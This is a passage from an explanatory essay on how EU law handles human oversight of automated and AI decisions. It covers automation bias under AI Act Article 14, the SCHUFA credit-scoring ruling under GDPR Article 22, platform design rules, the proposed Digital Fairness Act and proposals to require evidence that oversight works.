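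- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The Act qualifies these powers with the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require overseers to form their own view before seeing the output, or set a minimum for how many errors they should catch.

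Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that buys diagnostic software, for instance, is a deployer, and the software company is the provider.

Spain's VioGén estimates a woman's risk of becoming a victim again, a use on the AI Act's high-risk list. Officers cannot lower its score, which seems hard to reconcile with the power to override that Article 14 requires. But VioGén adds up fixed points without machine learning, so it may not meet the Act's definition of AI. In that case Article 14 would not apply, even though officers nearly always keep the score, because the definition depends on how software produces its output and not on how closely people follow it.

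### Why awareness of automation bias may not be enough

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's history to explain why lawmakers named this bias but not others, such as algorithm aversion.

Their main objection is that the Act only requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible. A provider could treat this as a duty to put a notice in the manual. Some measures, such as a lighter workload, reduce the bias without raising awareness of it, and a person can be aware of the bias and still have it. The experiments support this objection. Most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed that the AI made errors and still copied them, and the physicians in Qazi's study followed planted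 errors despite their training.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty concerning automation bias falls on the wrong organisation, or on only one of those that should bear it. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but deployers control how many cases an overseer handles, how tired the overseer is, and what happens to someone who overrides the system, all of which can affect automation bias. Article 14 gives the duty to providers, and Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the two articles together and hold deployers responsible for whatever they control. That reading is plausible, but a deployer can't be sure of it from the text.

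Too much attention to one bias could also make the opposite mistake more common. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and an overseer accepts 80 per cent of its wrong outputs and overrides 5 per cent of its right ones. The final error rate is 12.5 per cent. If a strong warning leads the overseer to accept only 60 per cent of the wrong outputs but override 10 per cent of the right ones, they catch twice as many of the algorithm's mistakes, but the final error rate rises to 15 per cent.

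A provider might still prefer the second result because the provider would have complied with the rule on automation bias. The deployer and the people whose cases the overseer got wrong would bear the consequences of the extra mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's emphasis may reflect a choice to tolerate human errors as long as people keep the power to decide.

Enforcement would be difficult too. A recruiter who accepts one bad recommendation may have shown automation bias, been careless or made an honest judgement. Establishing a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and preferably an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the information that overseers received or check the time stamps on their decisions. For example, a recruiter who approved 60 recommendations in ten minutes can't have read the applications carefully.

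The expert would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that women will be selected at a rate at least 80 per cent of men's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. That breaks the provider's standard, but EU discrimination law does not rely on a fixed percentage, so an overseer who approved the list might have been right.

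One proposal is for the AI Act's technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Companies would then have to keep up with the evidence on all the relevant biases. Testing each oversight arrangement would be the most reliable method, but the proposal's proponents doubt that lawmakers would require anything so expensive. A checklist would be cheaper, though it might also become the kind of formality they criticise.

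### The new timetable

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. A few days before they did, the EU postponed them with an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its introduction explains that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready, which made compliance harder than expected. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

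| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Human oversight in hiring, lending, policing and courts | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay also covers the duties of deployers under Article 26, which belong to the same chapter. A radiologist checking AI-marked mammograms will therefore have no right under the Act to suitable training or support before August 2028.

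The amending law also weakened a more general duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This reduces the legal risk for an employer whose overseers do not understand the software.

Some companies can avoid the high-risk rules by concluding from their own assessment that their system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only checks work a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier regard this as a gap, because such a system could still sway the person who reads its output. The gap is limited because software on the high-risk list always counts as high-risk if it profiles individuals, as most hiring and credit scores do. Companies that use the exemption must also document their reasons and register the system.

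### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice made that harder. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete some of the data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal how it weighted each factor because it considered this a trade secret. It also argued that the lender made the decision and it only supplied the score.

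The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Applicants would then have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank usually didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

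Under the judgment, a decision counts as automated if the score determines it in practice, even if an employee formally has the last word. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could fulfil all its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The court did not explain how strong the reliance has to be, and reliance is hard to measure. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment do not seem to have drawn strongly on their AI, but its bias still affected their choices. Even a very high rate of agreement with a system, like that of the Spanish police, doesn't show how strongly people relied on it, and someone refused a loan can't find out what the bank would have decided without the score. Police scores like VioGén's also fall under a separate EU directive, which has its own restriction on automated decisions.

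Article 22 has exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 can apply even when a human formally made the decision, so the remedy may be review by a second human. Unlike the first, the second hears from someone who knows the case and thinks the score is wrong.

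The Commission has also proposed changes to the data protection regulation, but these were not yet law in July 2026, according to White & Case. Duball reported in late November, in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, that Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, denied that the wider simplification of digital rules would weaken protections.

### Rules on feeds and deceptive design

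The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, requires online platforms that use recommender systems to describe in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what users see, and any ways users can change those factors. Mills's doubts about how much explanations help users apply here too.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. A chronological feed would comply, but so would a list of the posts most popular with all users, which might contain just as much angry or partisan material as the profiled version.

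The platform can also leave the profiled version as the default, which weakens the rule considerably because defaults are strong nudges. Facebook and Instagram went further and kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta, in a preliminary ruling, to remember the choice of its Dutch users.

The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to elections, public debate and fundamental rights, and undergo independent audits. These duties could address a feed's effect on opinion because they do not depend on each user changing a setting. But a company would need experiments like those on X to know how its ranking affects people's views, and it has little reason to publish bad results.

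Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it applies even without significant harm. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the platform's blue checkmarks deceptive. Anyone could buy one, but users might think X had verified who was behind the account.

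Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. An online shop that sells only its own goods is not a platform in this sense, so the rule does not apply to its chatbot.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would close much of this gap. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add rules on manipulative design, addictive features, influencers and personalised selling. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had yet to take positions, and that the law would apply 12 months after entering into force.

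Article 10 of the proposal would ban any business from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. It does not require significant harm, so it could cover the e-book chatbot that the AI Act seems to miss. But it regulates how a business designs and operates an "online interface", and a court might have to decide whether this includes the words a chatbot uses to praise one book and play down another. The proposal has separate rules for AI agents that act on people's behalf. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where such agents are involved.

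The proposal would ban ten practices outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. These bans should be easier to enforce than a general rule because a regulator only has to show that the practice took place. The Commission could add to the list and, in some cross-border cases, fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

Features that keep people on a service, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, would mostly remain on by default. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises this in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Companies would largely have to provide an off switch, leaving users to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default, but rejected the idea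 partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

The research on defaults supports Domínguez de Olazábal. If most people leave settings alone, an off switch will mainly help those already worried enough to look for it. The article's argument from a public consultation is weaker. Of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred an opt-in, but people who answer a consultation and already support regulation are not typical users. Some people also like autoplay, and an opt-in would make them search for it.

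### Twelve assumptions about human oversight

The EU's rules on oversight depend on what overseers can do in practice. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, identifies twelve common assumptions about this that it considers flawed, and illustrates each with a case. The table lists six of them.

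| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A British health chatbot missed signs of serious conditions, such as heart attacks |
| If a person supervises, the decision is not automated | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
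| Overseers have the means to override | Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or forbade overrides |
| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in how to interpret a domestic violence score |
| Overseers have suitable intentions | Australian welfare staff had targets for how many debt notices to issue |

The other assumptions are that systems will operate in the conditions their designers expected, that automation does not influence people's judgement, that people and machines work better together, that explanations improve oversight, that oversight can make up for a poor system, and that overseers are in a fit state to step in. The EDPS illustrates the last assumption with an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show.

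On explanations, it cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for written cases. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning did better, so the effect of explanations seems to depend on whether they help people find the error.

The Polish case is the most useful for judging Article 14. Between 2014 and 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the software, so they had the formal power that the AI Act requires. But they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override it, and some local managers feared that overrides would attract attention from higher authorities. A provider could not fix these problems by designing a better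 override function.

The EDPS chose these cases because something went wrong, so they can't show how often oversight fails. Some cases also only loosely match the assumption they illustrate. The British exam algorithm had an advisory group without power, which is a different problem from an official who can override a system but is reluctant to. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a system than as evidence against oversight in general.

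Even well-trained overseers with enough time would still face one difficulty. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Her argument is persuasive when the overseer has only the information the machine used, like the people who predicted students' maths results, but less so when the overseer can learn more, as a doctor can by talking to the patient.

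The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends treating a decision as automated by default wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. It also adopts four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to disagree and suitable intentions. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover the first two fairly well and the third in part, since deployers have to give overseers authority. They do not mention intentions, which an employer can easily undermine by rewarding speed.

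### Requiring evidence first

Ben Green, whose laboratory work with Yiling Chen tested how people use risk scores, thinks the problem lies in the policies themselves. Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others demand that oversight be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to expect people to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe. An agency can buy a questionable tool, promise that a person will check it, and blame that person when it fails.

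Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it in the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and evidence and could reject the proposal. To test oversight of a bail score, the agency might have judges decide similar cases with and without the score, and include some scores that it knew to be wrong.

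One objection is that this holds algorithms to a higher standard than people. No one required evidence that unaided judges were good at predicting misconduct before letting them set bail, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. A long wait for evidence could also delay useful tools, such as the AI support with which radiologists found more cancers in the Swedish mammography trial.

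But the Swedish trial also supports Green's case for testing human oversight. It tested the software and the radiologists together on more than 100,000 women, and Dane County ran a randomised trial in a working court. Such tests are expensive but feasible, at least for tools that will affect many people. Smaller agencies could share results, though oversight that works in one office may fail in another with twice the workload. The AI Act does not require such tests of the overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, because the Act requires "effective" oversight, companies should at least have to use measures supported by evidence.

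### Accountability and dignity

Human oversight may be worth keeping even if it does not make decisions more accurate. Someone who loses a benefit or stays in jail can reasonably want an official to take responsibility, give reasons and listen to objections, since an official, unlike an algorithm, can feel ashamed of a decision or be fired for it. Yeung criticizes some nudges on similar grounds, arguing that they treat a person as not worth reasoning with.

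A related reason for human oversight is fairness to the individual. A person's score is based on how others with similar records behaved. The computer scientist Reuben Binns has argued that individual justice requires considering each case on its own merits, and that only human judgement can do this. For example, a credit applicant may have missed payments because of an illness that isn't in the model's data. A reviewer who considers the illness shows the applicant respect, whether or not doing so makes predictions more accurate on average.

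These arguments don't justify every form of oversight, though. An official who approves a score in seconds has not considered the case on its merits and may not be able to explain the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled. A rule that puts someone in this position gives the public a person to blame, which is not the same as accountability. Overseers can also make decisions worse. Suppose an algorithm would make 60 mistakes in 1,000 cases and oversight raises this to 70. Ten more people would suffer a wrong decision, and they might not agree that having a human approve decisions justified the extra mistakes.

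Having people review appeals instead of every decision could reduce this conflict. An agency that spends three minutes checking each of 1,000 decisions uses 50 hours. If 100 people appeal, the same 50 hours would allow half an hour for each appeal, and the reviewer would hear facts that the algorithm did not have. Article 22 already provides for something like this when a company relies on a contract or consent.

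Appeals would help less in several of the cases described above. A rejected job applicant rarely knows enough to object, and a woman whose risk the police have underestimated needs protection before any appeal could finish. Someone would still have to check those decisions before they take effect, with enough time and information to find what the score missed.
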